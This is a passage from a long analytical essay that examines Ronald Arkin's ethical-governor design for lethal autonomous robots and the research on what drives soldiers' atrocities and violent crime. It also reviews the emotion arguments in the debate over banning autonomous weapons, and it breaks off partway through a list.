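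These figures have several weaknesses, although they seem to support the passion-over-reason view directly. Troops may hide what they have done even in a survey, which would make 10% too low. But Jelinek (2007), in *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct*, quotes officials as saying they chose the units exposed to the most combat, so the rate for all American troops in Iraq may have been lower. The 10% figure also covers hitting people and damaging property, not killing.

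The link with anger also doesn't show that anger caused the mistreatment. Harben reports that the rate also nearly doubled among soldiers who had seen heavy combat and among those who screened positive for a mental health problem. These groups probably overlap. Public Health Post's *How Helpful is Anger when Soldiers Return from Combat?* describes anger as a common response to a traumatic event in combat. A soldier who searches houses every day has more to be angry about than a clerk on a large base, and he also has more opportunities to damage property and mistreat civilians.

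Even if anger caused the entire difference, most of the mistreatment might have had other causes. Suppose a quarter of the troops had high anger and mistreated civilians at twice the rate of the rest. If the overall rate was 10%, it would be 16% among the angry troops and 8% among the others. Calming all the angry troops would have lowered the overall rate only to 8%. The troops with low anger may have had other strong feelings, such as fear, so this calculation doesn't show how an emotionless soldier would behave.

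Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013) separated some of these factors statistically in *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War*. Aggression had the strongest link with unethical conduct, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 means no link. Witnessing atrocities (0.14) and fighting (0.13) had weaker links, and post-traumatic stress disorder had almost none (0.04). This gives Arkin some support, since aggression was still linked to unethical conduct after the researchers accounted for combat. But aggression is a way of behaving as well as a feeling, so it partly overlaps with the misconduct it is supposed to explain.

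Arkin also quotes survey results that have little to do with anger. Of the soldiers and Marines, 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or obtain important information. Over a quarter of soldiers and a third of Marines did not agree that their officers and sergeants had made it clear that they must not mistreat civilians. A Marine who believes that every Iraqi is an insurgent does not know better, so the Knowledge claim is false of him, and calming him down would not correct his belief. However, troops did not necessarily act on these attitudes. The Army's acting surgeon general told reporters that the troops who approved of torture were not torturing anyone.

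The survey supports Arkin's point about monitoring better than his point about emotion. Arkin reports that only 40% of Marines and 55% of soldiers said they would turn in a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. A robot's camera could record such an incident, but so could a camera on a soldier's helmet.

*Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making* draws a different lesson from the same survey. It notes that soldiers who handled human remains mistreated civilians more, and suggests taking soldiers out of combat by giving them remotely controlled robots. The operators would see less of what makes soldiers angry, and a human would still decide whether to fire.

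### How the ethical governor works

Arkin did more than argue that such a robot was possible. His laboratory built a prototype of its control software and ran it in simulation. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the main safeguard, a program they call the ethical governor. They took the name from the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the machinery that carries it out. Before the robot can fire, the attack has to pass these checks:

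1. A commander has authorised lethal force, someone has accepted responsibility for it, and the attack serves a military need.
2. The robot is sufficiently certain what the target is.
3. No active prohibition applies. Programmers write the prohibitions in advance from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the military's orders about when troops may use force. A single violation blocks the attack.
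4. At least one rule of engagement requires the attack. If the law permits it but no order requires it, the robot holds its fire.
5. The expected harm to civilians is proportionate. The program searches through weapons, firing patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. If even the best option would do too much harm for the importance of the target, the robot holds its fire.

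When the governor blocks an attack, it reports which rule was responsible so that the robot can make a new plan and its commander knows what happened.

In one simulation, a drone finds a group of enemy fighters attending a funeral in an area where it has permission to attack. The drone's ordinary software proposes to fire, as it does at any enemy it identifies. One of the prohibitions protects cultural property, and it applies whenever the robot has identified a target near a cultural landmark. The program classes the cemetery as a landmark, so the governor blocks the attack.

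Arkin and colleagues based this case loosely on a real one. *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Arkin, 2014) cites a 2006 news report that the American military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The program therefore reached the same decision that people had already made.

In another of Arkin's test cases, a helicopter crew has destroyed a truck, and the pilot reports that a man nearby is wounded. A second person, apparently a commander, immediately orders the pilot to hit him, and the pilot kills him. Nothing in the transcript suggests that either speaker was angry. Under the governor's rules, an enemy whom the robot has already identified becomes a noncombatant once he is wounded and out of action, so the robot should hold its fire and ask friendly forces to take him prisoner. That would have saved the man's life, provided the robot could tell that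 he was wounded, which Arkin lists as an unsolved research problem.

The good conduct in these simulations comes from rules that people wrote in advance. None of the governor's five checks depends on the robot having no emotions. Engineers could put the same program between a furious pilot's trigger and the missile, and it would block the same shots. Without the governor, a calm robot would have attacked the funeral, because its ordinary software proposed the attack.

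### Putting guilt back into the machine

Arkin never thought an ethical robot should lack everything resembling emotion. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, he wrote that moral behaviour involves moral emotions and complained that machine ethicists had largely ignored them. Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* quotes the conclusion of Arkin's first long report on the project, from 2007. Among the problems still to solve, it already lists how a robot should use "reflective and affective processing" to adapt after breaking a rule.

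Arkin chose guilt from Jonathan Haidt's list of moral emotions, which also includes anger, shame and compassion. According to a press account reproduced in *Guilty robots make it into NYT* (Wallach and Allen, 2009), he chose it because guilt condemns a particular act and can lead to constructive change. This led to a second program, the ethical adaptor, which runs after an attack and compares the harm the robot predicted with the harm that followed. If the actual harm was worse by more than a set margin, the program raises a number that represents guilt. Criticism from human operators can also raise this number.

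Arkin and colleagues adapted their formula from a psychological model of how likely a person is to feel guilty:

Guilt = a × (β − θ)

Here β measures how bad the outcome was. The program calculates it by multiplying each kind of harm by a weight and adding up the results. θ is a threshold that the operators set for each robot before the mission. The factor *a* lies between 0 and 1 and gets smaller as the mission becomes more important.

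In their worked example, a robot helicopter predicts no harm to civilians and drops a guided bomb on an enemy unit. The bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The table shows the calculation, which leaves out the threshold.

| Kind of harm | Amount | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | 0 | Infinite | 0 |
| Civilian casualties | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 1 | 50 | 50 |
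| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allows | 1 | 25 | 25 |

The points come to 77. The mission is of medium importance, so the program multiplies them by 0.75 to get a guilt level of 57.75, out of a maximum of 100. That is enough to disable the guided bombs, the most destructive weapons on board. The robot then attacks a second target with missiles, killing more civilians than it predicted. Guilt, which never falls during a mission, now reaches the maximum, and every weapon shuts down. The robot can still carry out reconnaissance, but it cannot fire again until people have reviewed the mission, unless an operator overrides the restriction.

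Arkin and colleagues stress that the number does not mean the robot feels anything. It works like penalty points on a driving licence, which can get a dangerous driver banned whether or not he is sorry. Human guilt may do more, because a soldier who feels guilty about a death may question the order that led to it or refuse a similar order the next day, while the adaptor can only take away weapons.

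The weights also make the robot's guilt depend more on whether it predicted the harm than on the deaths themselves. If the robot had predicted the same two deaths and the same damage, and the target had been important enough to allow them, its guilt would have risen by at most 1.5 points. Arkin and colleagues describe the weights as arbitrary placeholders, so the exact figures mean little. But they deliberately reduced guilt on important missions. The same bombing would add 77 points on a minor mission and 38.5 on a vital one. The laws of war allow more incidental harm when the military advantage is greater, but the formula also builds in an excuse people often use to quiet a guilty conscience, that the mission was too important.

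Arkin and colleagues left compassion out, partly because they had found few usable models of it. They acknowledge that some people would consider this a serious deficit, but reply that the laws of war already contain a good deal of compassion, so a robot that strictly obeys them shows it to civilians and the wounded. However, the law also permits acts that a compassionate person might refuse to commit. It generally allows a soldier to shoot an enemy conscript who is asleep, for example. Some soldiers would not do it, but a robot without compassion would if ordered to.

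Arkin wanted to leave out the feelings he thought lead soldiers to commit crimes, but to imitate guilt, which restrains them. His design therefore fits neither the Remedy claim that less passion means less wrongdoing nor the Design claim that an agent with no passion would be safer. The cases of brain-injured patients who lost their guilt but kept their tempers suggest that he was right to treat the two kinds of feeling differently.

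### Calm motives for killing civilians

Arkin's own account of why people kill civilians casts doubt on the importance of anger. In his 2010 article he gives a list of twelve motives, taken from Hugo Slim's book *Killing Civilians*. Revenge is plainly a passion, and so is the lust for power. Recklessness, such as shooting at anything that moves, may come from panic. But the list also includes these:

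- utility, where killing civilians helps to win the war
- necessity, where the weaker side attacks civilians because it cannot defeat an army
- punishment, to force a population to obey
- profit, including looting
- pre-emption, where the killers get rid of people who might fight them later
- sacrifice, where some groups must die for a greater good.

An officer could act on any of these motives without losing his temper. He might order a village burned because he calculates that the next one will then stop sheltering guerrillas. Researchers have studied how often such motives lead to atrocities.

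Arkin comments that these forms of thinking are "alien to current artificial intelligence efforts" and will probably remain so. His claim is convincing for revenge, but much less so for utility or pre-emption. Finding the action that best serves a goal is one of the oldest problems in artificial intelligence. A program given the goal of winning a war, and no rule against killing civilians, could calculate that killing them would help.

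His own governor does some of this reasoning. When it checks proportionality, it weighs the importance of a target against the civilians who may die, and Arkin and colleagues describe this step as utilitarian. An important difference is that the governor forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and allows their deaths only as a side effect that it tries to minimise. But that difference comes from the prohibitions, and deleting them would make the robot much more dangerous without making it any angrier.

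Arkin may have meant only that nobody was trying to build machines that think in these ways. He adds that engineers should not equip armed robots with such rationalisations. That is sound advice, but it gives no reason to expect that a machine without passions would avoid this kind of reasoning on its own.

The same article contains evidence for the cold-agent view, that the worst wrongdoing comes from a lack of feeling. Arkin worries about drone operators who kill people in Afghanistan from bases in Nevada. He cites the historian Joanna Bourke on how technology emotionally distances soldiers from their victims, and the psychologist Dave Grossman on how people who kill from far away can pretend their victims are not human and so feel no regret. Arkin thinks this distance makes atrocities harder to reduce. If so, soldiers sometimes do more harm because they feel too little, and a robot that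 feels nothing is as emotionally distant from its victims as possible. Arkin proposes restraining the technology itself, so good behaviour again depends on the rules.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics doubted that a robot could tell a fighter from a civilian. Every later check depends on this distinction, because a ban on attacking civilians doesn't protect a farmer if the program mistakes his spade for a rifle. Arkin and colleagues conceded that existing technology could not reliably identify people in most situations. They expected better sensors and faster computers to solve the problem eventually. Until then, they replied, a robot could hold its fire and look for more evidence when an identification was uncertain. That safeguard would fail if the program assigned high confidence to a wrong identification.

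*Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, from IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, objects that the adaptor's programmed guilt takes effect only after the robot has done something terrible. It adds that Arkin admits this and that human guilt works the same way. But people also anticipate guilt, which stops many of them from acting. In Arkin's design, the governor is meant to prevent the first mistake. Arkin and colleagues argue that a robot able to lay down its weapons after an unexpected result is better than one that cannot. They also hoped that reviews after each mission would produce new prohibitions, but had not yet built that part.

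Lin and colleagues were concerned about malfunctions, which can kill people without anyone being angry. In October 2007 a semi-autonomous cannon belonging to the South African army malfunctioned, killing nine of the army's own soldiers and wounding 14. Large programs, they add, contain millions of lines of code, and no single programmer can be certain how the parts will interact. Arkin usually replies to worries about error that robots should be judged against human performance, not perfection. That standard is reasonable, but he tested his software only in simulation, so there was no field performance to compare with that of soldiers.

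Some people asked whom a court could punish if a robot committed a war crime. Arkin answers in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* that robots are not moral agents, so a human must always bear responsibility. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes software designed to advise operators of that responsibility before a mission begins. Arkin also wanted robots to be able to refuse unlawful orders, but his design lets operators override its restrictions if they explicitly accept responsibility and a later review. A commander who wanted revenge could use the override, so a robot that feels no anger could still carry out an attack motivated by a human's anger.

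When Schneier, a security expert, posted Arkin's conclusions on his blog in 2008, one reader objected to the word "ethics" and suggested replacing it with "rules of engagement". Arkin could accept most of that, because he wanted robots to obey laws that people had already agreed on, not to work out their own morality. Another reader feared machines that were absolutely certain they were doing right. Such machines could act on mistaken convictions even without passion.

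By 2014 Arkin had narrowed his proposal, recommending such robots only for specialised tasks, such as clearing rooms or guarding a border, and only alongside soldiers. He supported a moratorium on deploying them until they met international standards, but thought an outright ban was premature. He still believed that "simply being human is the weakest point in the kill chain". His argument became part of the diplomatic debate over banning these weapons.

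He also wanted to use the robots only in wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians, and not in counterinsurgency. The American troops in the 2006 survey were fighting insurgents, often among civilians. The misconduct Arkin cites most often therefore occurred in a kind of war where he did not recommend using his robots.

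## What drives atrocities and violent crime

Arkin's list of twelve motives for killing civilians does not show how common each one is. Criminologists, army doctors and historians have studied the usual causes of violence. Some of their findings support the passion-over-reason view, especially for fights and killings between individuals in peacetime, but the view explains massacres and other crimes by organised groups much less well.

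### Anger and drink

Psychologists distinguish reactive aggression, harm done in anger or fear, from instrumental aggression, harm done as a planned means to an end. Punching a stranger over a spilled beer is reactive, while hitting a shopkeeper to get at the till is instrumental.

Much everyday killing looks reactive. In *Patterns in Criminal Homicide* (1958), the criminologist Marvin Wolfgang went through police files on 588 killings in Philadelphia. About a third started with a trivial quarrel, such as an insult or a shove. In nearly two-thirds, the killer, the victim or both had been drinking.

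Experiments provide better evidence than police files on whether drinking causes violence. Police files cannot separate the effect of alcohol from the effect of the places where people drink, which also bring strangers together late at night. Brad Bushman and Harris Cooper pooled 30 experiments in *Effects of Alcohol on Human Aggression* (1990). In a typical experiment, participants competed against an opponent and chose the strength of the electric shock he would get when he lost. People who had drunk alcohol behaved more aggressively than people who had drunk a placebo.

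This is good evidence for the Lapse claim, since alcohol weakens self-control without giving anyone a reason to attack. It is weaker evidence for the Knowledge claim, because a drunk man may mistake an accidental bump for an insult and sincerely believe, until he sobers up, that the other man deserved to be hit.

Many killings are instrumental, meaning that the killer uses violence to achieve a goal, rather than reactive. Michael Woodworth and Stephen Porter studied the files of 125 imprisoned killers in Canada for *In Cold Blood* (2002). They judged 93% of the killings by psychopaths to be mainly instrumental, along with nearly half of those by other offenders. The two kinds also overlap. A woman who learns that her business partner has cheated her may be furious for a month and spend that month planning how to burn down his house. She wants revenge because she is angry, and she reasons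 carefully about how to get it, which is close to Hume's view that reason serves the passions.

### Children with poor self-control

The best-known evidence that weak self-control leads to crime comes from Dunedin, New Zealand, where researchers have followed 1,037 people since early childhood. *Comments on "Crime and the Family"* (Moffitt and Ross, 2011) summarises the results up to age 32. Parents, teachers, observers and the children themselves rated each child's self-control between the ages of three and eleven, and the researchers combined these ratings into one score. They then searched court records in New Zealand and Australia.

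Courts had convicted 24% of the Dunedin group of a crime by age 32. The rate fell steadily as childhood self-control rose, from 43% among the fifth of children with the least to 13% among the fifth with the most. The link held after the researchers allowed for IQ and the family's social class. They also studied 504 pairs of non-identical British twins. The twin with poorer self-control at five was more likely to behave antisocially at twelve, so differences between families do not fully explain the link.

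These differences are large, and few participants dropped out. *A gradient of childhood self-control predicts health, wealth, and public safety* (2011) adds that children whose self-control improved as they grew up did better than their early scores predicted. But Poulton, Moffitt and Silva acknowledge in *The Dunedin Multidisciplinary Health and Development Study* (2015) that a study of this design cannot establish causation.

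Even if poor self-control did cause the whole difference, a good deal of crime would remain. If everyone in the Dunedin study had offended at the rate of the fifth with the most self-control, the share with a conviction would have fallen from 24% to 13%. Convictions also miss offenders who never get caught, and self-control probably helps people avoid getting caught, as it might help a bookkeeper who hides fraud by keeping two sets of accounts.

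The raters also measured more than passion. According to Duke University, the score covered low tolerance of frustration, restlessness, giving up on tasks and acting before thinking, and a restless boy is not necessarily angry.

Fergusson, Boden and Horwood repeated the analysis in *Childhood self-control and adult outcomes* with 1,265 children born in Christchurch, another New Zealand city. They built a similar score from ratings at ages six to twelve and followed the children to age 30. The offences in the first two columns are self-reported.

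| Childhood self-control | Ten or more violent offences | Ten or more property offences | Arrested or convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 18.6% | 17.1% | 46.2% |
| Second fifth | 11.0% | 11.9% | 25.7% |
| Middle fifth | 9.3% | 7.0% | 23.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 2.8% | 7.0% | 11.3% |
| Highest fifth | 1.9% | 4.2% | 8.1% |

The pattern matches Dunedin's and is steepest for violence. When Fergusson and his colleagues adjusted for childhood conduct problems, such as aggression and defiance, self-control was no longer significantly linked to repeated property crime or to arrest and conviction. It still predicted repeated violence, with 31% lower odds for each standard deviation of extra self-control.

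This is roughly what we would expect if passion causes many assaults but fewer thefts. But some of the link with violence may be circular, because the self-control score included whether a child got into fights and was quick to lose his temper. Self-control and conduct problems were also so closely correlated (−0.76) that they are hard to separate, and if poor self-control causes conduct problems, adjusting for them hides part of its effect. Fergusson and colleagues say they cannot tell which explanation is right.

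### An American brigade in Iraq

War is a harder test, because soldiers have more reason to be angry than most people and also work under orders. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues studied an American brigade of about 3,500 soldiers during a 15-month tour in Iraq (*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, 2011). After the 2006 survey that Arkin relied on and a second survey with similar results, the commanding general ordered ethics training for everyone under his command.

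The training took 60 to 90 minutes. Officers taught the leaders directly below them, who taught the next level down, until every small unit had discussed the subject with its own leader. Participants watched clips from war films, including a scene from *Platoon* in which soldiers attack villagers in a rage, and talked about what they should do in such situations. The researchers compared anonymous answers from 397 soldiers surveyed before the training with answers from 421 surveyed about three months after it.

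| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed at civilians | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

All these changes were statistically significant except the fall in hitting and kicking, which could be due to chance. The soldiers surveyed after the training had seen more combat, so one might have expected them to behave worse. But the army trained the whole brigade, so there was no untrained group for comparison. Soldiers who had just heard their sergeant condemn misconduct may also have been less willing to admit it.

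If the improvement is real, it is evidence against the view that soldiers mistreat civilians simply because they lose control. The lesson covered coping with stress, but an hour's discussion could hardly have made men who were still under attack much calmer. It could, however, make clear what their leaders expected. In a separate essay, *Engaged Leadership*, Warner (2011) stressed that soldiers heard this from the person who led them every day, not from a chaplain or a lawyer.

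The researchers also looked for differences between soldiers who mistreated civilians and those who did not. They counted hitting, kicking and damaging property as mistreatment, and scored each soldier's combat experience from 0 to 45. Combat experience was the only significant predictor when they considered all the factors together. Each extra point raised the odds of mistreatment by about 7%, so ten extra points roughly doubled them.

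Post-traumatic stress disorder does not appear to make soldiers more likely to mistreat civilians. Soldiers who screened positive for it had 4.2 times the odds of doing so, but they had also seen the most combat. After the researchers controlled for combat, the odds ratio was 1.00, meaning no difference. Only 28 soldiers in this analysis had mistreated anyone, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Still, Wilk and colleagues also found almost no link in their separate analysis of soldiers in Iraq.

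It is unclear why combat leads to misconduct. Warner and colleagues mention veterans who describe uncontrollable rage after losing a close comrade, which would fit the passion-over-reason view, but they did not measure anger. A soldier who fights often may also come to see every civilian as a threat, or copy the rest of his platoon.

### Group pressure and authority

*The Roots of Behaviour in War* (Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard, 2004) is a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war. It draws on earlier research, a survey of some 15,000 people in 15 war zones, and questionnaires from about a hundred fighters or former fighters in each of four countries: Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, Georgia and the Republic of the Congo.

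Nearly everyone Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard asked accepted that war has limits and that fighters must not attack civilians. Respondents disagreed about particular cases, such as civilians who help the enemy. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard concluded that people who commit war crimes are seldom sadistic or irrational. They wrote that soldiers fight mainly because of group pressure, more than from "hatred or even fear", since they want their comrades' respect and do not want to let them down.

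They also attributed the crimes to authority. Explicit orders to commit crimes seemed less common than a commander's silence, which his men took as permission. They attributed some crimes to passion, because fighters who had suffered violence or humiliation were more likely to break the rules soon afterwards, partly for revenge. They thought drugs and alcohol contributed to atrocities too, though they had not studied this.

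This supports the first half of the Knowledge claim, because most fighters know the rules, but it does not show that passion makes them break those rules. The evidence is also limited. Questionnaire answers describe what people believe or intend rather than what they do, and a man who has killed civilians has an obvious reason to mention his orders and comrades before his hatred.

The Red Cross returned to the subject in 2018 with Terry and McQuinn's *The Roots of Restraint in War*, which relied less on what fighters said about themselves. It describes cases in which armed groups held back. In April 2017, three armed groups fought over Kodok, a town in South Sudan. Fighters looted the rest of the town but left the hospital building alone, and its wooden doors were still padlocked when the staff came back. The Red Cross had asked all sides to spare it, but the same request had failed elsewhere.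 Red Cross staff concluded that commanders protected this hospital largely because they wanted the population to stay.

Terry and McQuinn give other examples of selective violence. The Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka committed many kinds of extreme violence against civilians but rarely sexual violence. The Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda reduced its attacks during peace talks and resumed them all seven times the talks collapsed. Fighters' tempers are unlikely to have followed the negotiations that closely. Their leaders evidently decided when to attack civilians, whatever the fighters felt during the attacks.

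Researchers for the same study surveyed 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers. In one experiment, Australians had to advise a commander whether to attack an important bomb-maker in a residential area, where civilians would probably die. Some read that the unit's legal officer considered the attack unlawful, some that most of their unit considered it unethical, and some read both. Officers' support for the attack fell most when they read both. Group pressure can protect civilians as well as endanger them. In another experiment, soldiers in both armies moved towards restraint when they learned that comrades favoured it, though learning that more than half the unit did so added little to the effect.

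The two Red Cross studies disagree about how to use this. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard recommended clear orders and punishments, because they thought a soldier in a group does not make his own moral decisions. Terry and McQuinn found that soldiers also respond to values such as honour, and argued that these matter most when a small unit is far from its commanders. They describe an exercise at Australia's Royal Military College in which instructors tried to persuade hungry, sleep-deprived cadets to commit simulated crimes. Many agreed, and were shocked when they later heard the recordings. Those who agreed knew the crimes were wrong, as the passion-over-reason view predicts, but tiredness and an instructor's authority made them give in.

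Surveys and exercises are only indirect evidence of conduct in battle. Bell (2024), in *Can IHL training influence military conduct in war?*, notes that little quantitative research has tested whether training in the laws of war changes what fighters do.

### Reserve Police Battalion 101

Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) reconstructs the crimes of Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of about 500 men, from statements that about 210 of them gave to prosecutors in the 1960s. Most were middle-aged reservists from Hamburg. Few were committed Nazis, and they had seen almost no combat, so they had no dead comrades to avenge.

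In July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to round up the Jews of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland. They were to send men of working age to a camp and shoot the women, the children and the old. Trapp was close to tears as he gave the order. He then offered to excuse any of the older policemen who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward. The rest shot some 1,500 people that day.

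Browning estimated that 10% to 20% of the men assigned to shoot avoided it or stopped partway through. The others continued, although nearly all were horrified at first. They were not acting under threat of death, since no defence lawyer at the postwar trials could document a case of severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. Browning put more weight on conformity. A man who stepped out left an appalling job to his comrades and looked like a coward, and those who refused tended to call themselves too weak to shoot, which avoided accusing the others. The battalion went on to shoot at least 38,000 Jews and help deport 45,000 more to the Treblinka death camp.

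For these men, passion and reason often had the opposite roles from those in the passion-over-reason view. Their strongest immediate feelings were horror and disgust, which made them want to stop, and some did stop because they could not bear it. Alcohol also played a different role than it does in a bar fight. One policeman recalled that his comrades drank because the life they were leading was intolerable sober.

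Daniel Goldhagen read many of the same statements and rejected Browning's explanation in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996). He argued that the men killed because they hated Jews and believed Jews deserved to die. He thought Browning had trusted the killers too much. German law treated killing from race hatred as murder, so a suspect had good reason to tell prosecutors about his disgust and keep quiet about his antisemitism. Goldhagen also pointed to the men's gratuitous cruelty and the cheerful photographs they took.

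Browning replied that conformity and antisemitism could both have played a part, and that he had not believed everything the men said. He noted that the battalion included a few men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in Germany's political culture and seem to have behaved much like the others, though the evidence about them is too thin to settle the argument. But neither historian describes men whose passions overcame their better judgment. Goldhagen thought their judgment was itself monstrous, while Browning thought many knew or felt that the killing was wrong and did it anyway for the sake of their standing with other men.

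### How people excuse themselves

People who accept a moral rule normally expect to feel guilty if they break it, but this often fails to stop them. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), the psychologist Albert Bandura argues that moral standards restrain people only when something activates them, and that people have many ways to prevent this. His *Selective Moral Disengagement* (2002) sets out eight of them. A mortar crew might use them, for example, when their captain orders them to shell a market where enemy fighters buy food.

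| Mechanism | What a member of the crew might tell himself |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | "If they take this valley, they will kill our families." |
| Sanitising language | "We are disrupting a supply point." |
| Comparison with something worse | "Last month they shelled a school." |
| Shifting responsibility upwards | "The captain picked the target." |
| Spreading responsibility around | "All I did was carry the shells." |
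| Playing down the harm | "Most people will have gone home by now." |
| Dehumanising the victims | "They are vermin." |
| Blaming the victims | "They should not have fed the enemy." |

Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard found fighters using most of these. They constantly heard the excuse that the enemy breaks the rules too. They also warn that the process is gradual. Each crime makes the next one easier, because a man who has shelled one market can't refuse to shell another without admitting that he should have refused the first time.

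The excuses people give after harming someone may have had nothing to do with why they did it. *Disinhibition of Aggression through Diffusion of Responsibility and Dehumanization of Victims* (1975), by Bandura and two colleagues, reports an experiment on whether dehumanising victims and sharing responsibility beforehand make people more aggressive. Students supervised other people's decisions and punished bad ones with what they believed were electric shocks. They chose stronger shocks if they had first overheard an assistant describe the people they would be punishing as animals, or if they shared responsibility for the choice.

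None of the thoughts in the table requires strong emotion, and several require some reasoning. A soldier can make excuses for himself when he is calm as well as when he is enraged, so more time to think might only help him find a better excuse.

### Violence that seems right to the person who does it

In *Virtuous Violence* (2014), the anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue that most violent people are acting on their moral standards, whereas Bandura's offenders have to switch theirs off. They think they ought to hurt the victim, usually to set a relationship right. A father beats his son to teach him respect, a gang member shoots a rival to avenge a friend, and a family kills a daughter they believe has disgraced them. Fiske and Rai collected examples like these from many cultures and periods, including duels, initiation rites and human sacrifice.

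If they are right, the Knowledge claim is false of most violence. Their theory also offers another explanation for Wolfgang's barroom killings. A man who stabs someone over an insult may be furious, but he may also believe that a man who lets an insult pass deserves contempt. If he regrets the stabbing the next day, when he is sober, that would be some evidence that his fury mattered more than this belief, though he might only regret being in jail.

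Fiske and Rai's examples show that morally motivated violence is widespread, but they are not a representative sample, so they do not show that most violence is morally motivated. The evidence also relies heavily on how violent people explain themselves, and a man who hit his wife because he was drunk may prefer to say she needed a lesson. Fiske and Rai's idea of morality is also broad. Almost any attack on someone the attacker knows affects their relationship, so a critic can fairly ask what would count as an exception. Robbery is one, and they accept that some violence is purely for gain.

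In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (2017), Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham later reported that people were more willing to harm a dehumanised stranger for money, but no more willing to harm him as a punishment. A person who wants to punish someone presumably wants a victim who can understand and suffer. Bandura's account may therefore fit the mortar crew better than it fits the family who kill their daughter.

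### What an agent without emotions would change

None of these researchers measured how much of the world's violence each explanation accounts for, and many crimes fit several. The table sorts their findings by the explanations that compete with the passion-over-reason view. The last column is an inference about an agent, such as a machine, that has no emotions and follows its commander's orders.

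| Explanation | Examples | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Passion over reason | Drunken fights; rage after a comrade's death | It would avoid these, but would carry out an enraged commander's orders |
| Calculated gain | Robbery; attacks on civilians between peace talks | It would not rob for itself, but would keep any attack its commander planned |
| Moral conviction | Revenge killings; the battalion, on Goldhagen's account | It would keep these if its orders or goals contained the conviction |
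| Obedience and excuse-making | The mortar crew; the battalion, on Browning's account | It could enlarge these, because it would need neither courage to shoot nor an excuse |
| Missing concern for others | Planned killings by psychopaths | It would not kill for amusement, but no pity would hold it back |

The benefits could be considerable. Such an agent would not get drunk, smash a family's furniture because a bomb had killed its friend, join in a crime to keep its comrades' respect, or stay silent to protect them.

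The main danger comes from obedience. Trapp needed hundreds of men to murder the people of Józefów. He had to face them and give the order, and as many as a fifth of those assigned to shoot got out of it. That was far too few to save the village, but each refusal forced someone else to do the shooting. With obedient machines, he would have faced no refusals and would not have needed to persuade anyone that the victims were enemies or to hand out drink afterwards.

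Obedience would make good orders more effective too. A commander who wanted a hospital spared could rely on machines to leave it alone, even after a day of heavy losses. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard thought that war crimes more often follow from a commander's silence than from his orders. If so, machines would prevent many of these crimes if they attacked nobody without an explicit, recorded order, but none if they treated silence as permission. Recorded orders would also make it harder for a commander to deny ordering the rest.

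## Emotion in the debate over banning autonomous weapons

Since 2012, human rights groups have campaigned for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack their own targets. They object partly because a machine has no compassion for the people it attacks. Some defenders of the weapons answer that a machine also has no fear or anger, which they consider major causes of war crimes. The two sides disagree about whether emotion makes soldiers behave better or worse. But emotion matters less to the debate than both sides suggest. The American government has made its case without mentioning emotion, and several of the campaigners' objections would apply even to a robot with feelings.

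### Compassion as a check on killing

The best-known early argument against autonomous weapons is *Losing Humanity* (2012), which Human Rights Watch produced with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School. It argued that fully autonomous weapons could not meet the laws of war and would also weaken "non-legal" safeguards for civilians. On releasing the report, Human Rights Watch (2012) said that these weapons would lack human qualities that help prevent the killing of civilians.

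The report mainly emphasized compassion. A soldier who sees a frightened family in a doorway may hold his fire even if nobody would punish him for shooting. The report also warned that a dictator can never be sure his troops will fire on their own people, but could be sure that robots would. It acknowledged the argument that robots would not kill out of fear or anger, but responded that emotions do not always lead to irrational killing.

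Human Rights Watch claimed only that feeling prevents some wrongdoing, which is more modest than the cold-agent view that the worst wrongdoing comes from a lack of feeling. How much it prevents depends on how many people refuse. The German policemen who avoided taking part in the shooting at Józefów were too few to save anyone. In Manila in 1986, by contrast, Marines in armoured vehicles refused to attack the crowds blocking their way, and President Marcos fled within days. Compassion was probably not the Marines' only reason for stopping.

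According to Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, earlier opponents had given many other reasons, including that robots cannot tell civilians from fighters, that robots make wars more likely, and that people may have a right to be killed only by other people. None of these arguments requires a view about emotion. Human Rights Watch concentrated on protecting civilians, the subject most likely to interest armies and humanitarian lawyers.

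According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), a coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began work in April 2013, and 117 states agreed that November to hold a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch has kept the argument about compassion, writing in a 2025 report quoted by Common Dreams that these weapons "do not possess emotions like compassion that can generate restraint to violence".

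### The case for the weapons

American officials set out their case in the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the UN talks. They listed five ways in which the technology could reduce the risk to civilians:

- munitions that destroy or disable themselves when they are no longer needed
- software that makes commanders more aware of civilians nearby
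- better estimates of the damage an attack will do
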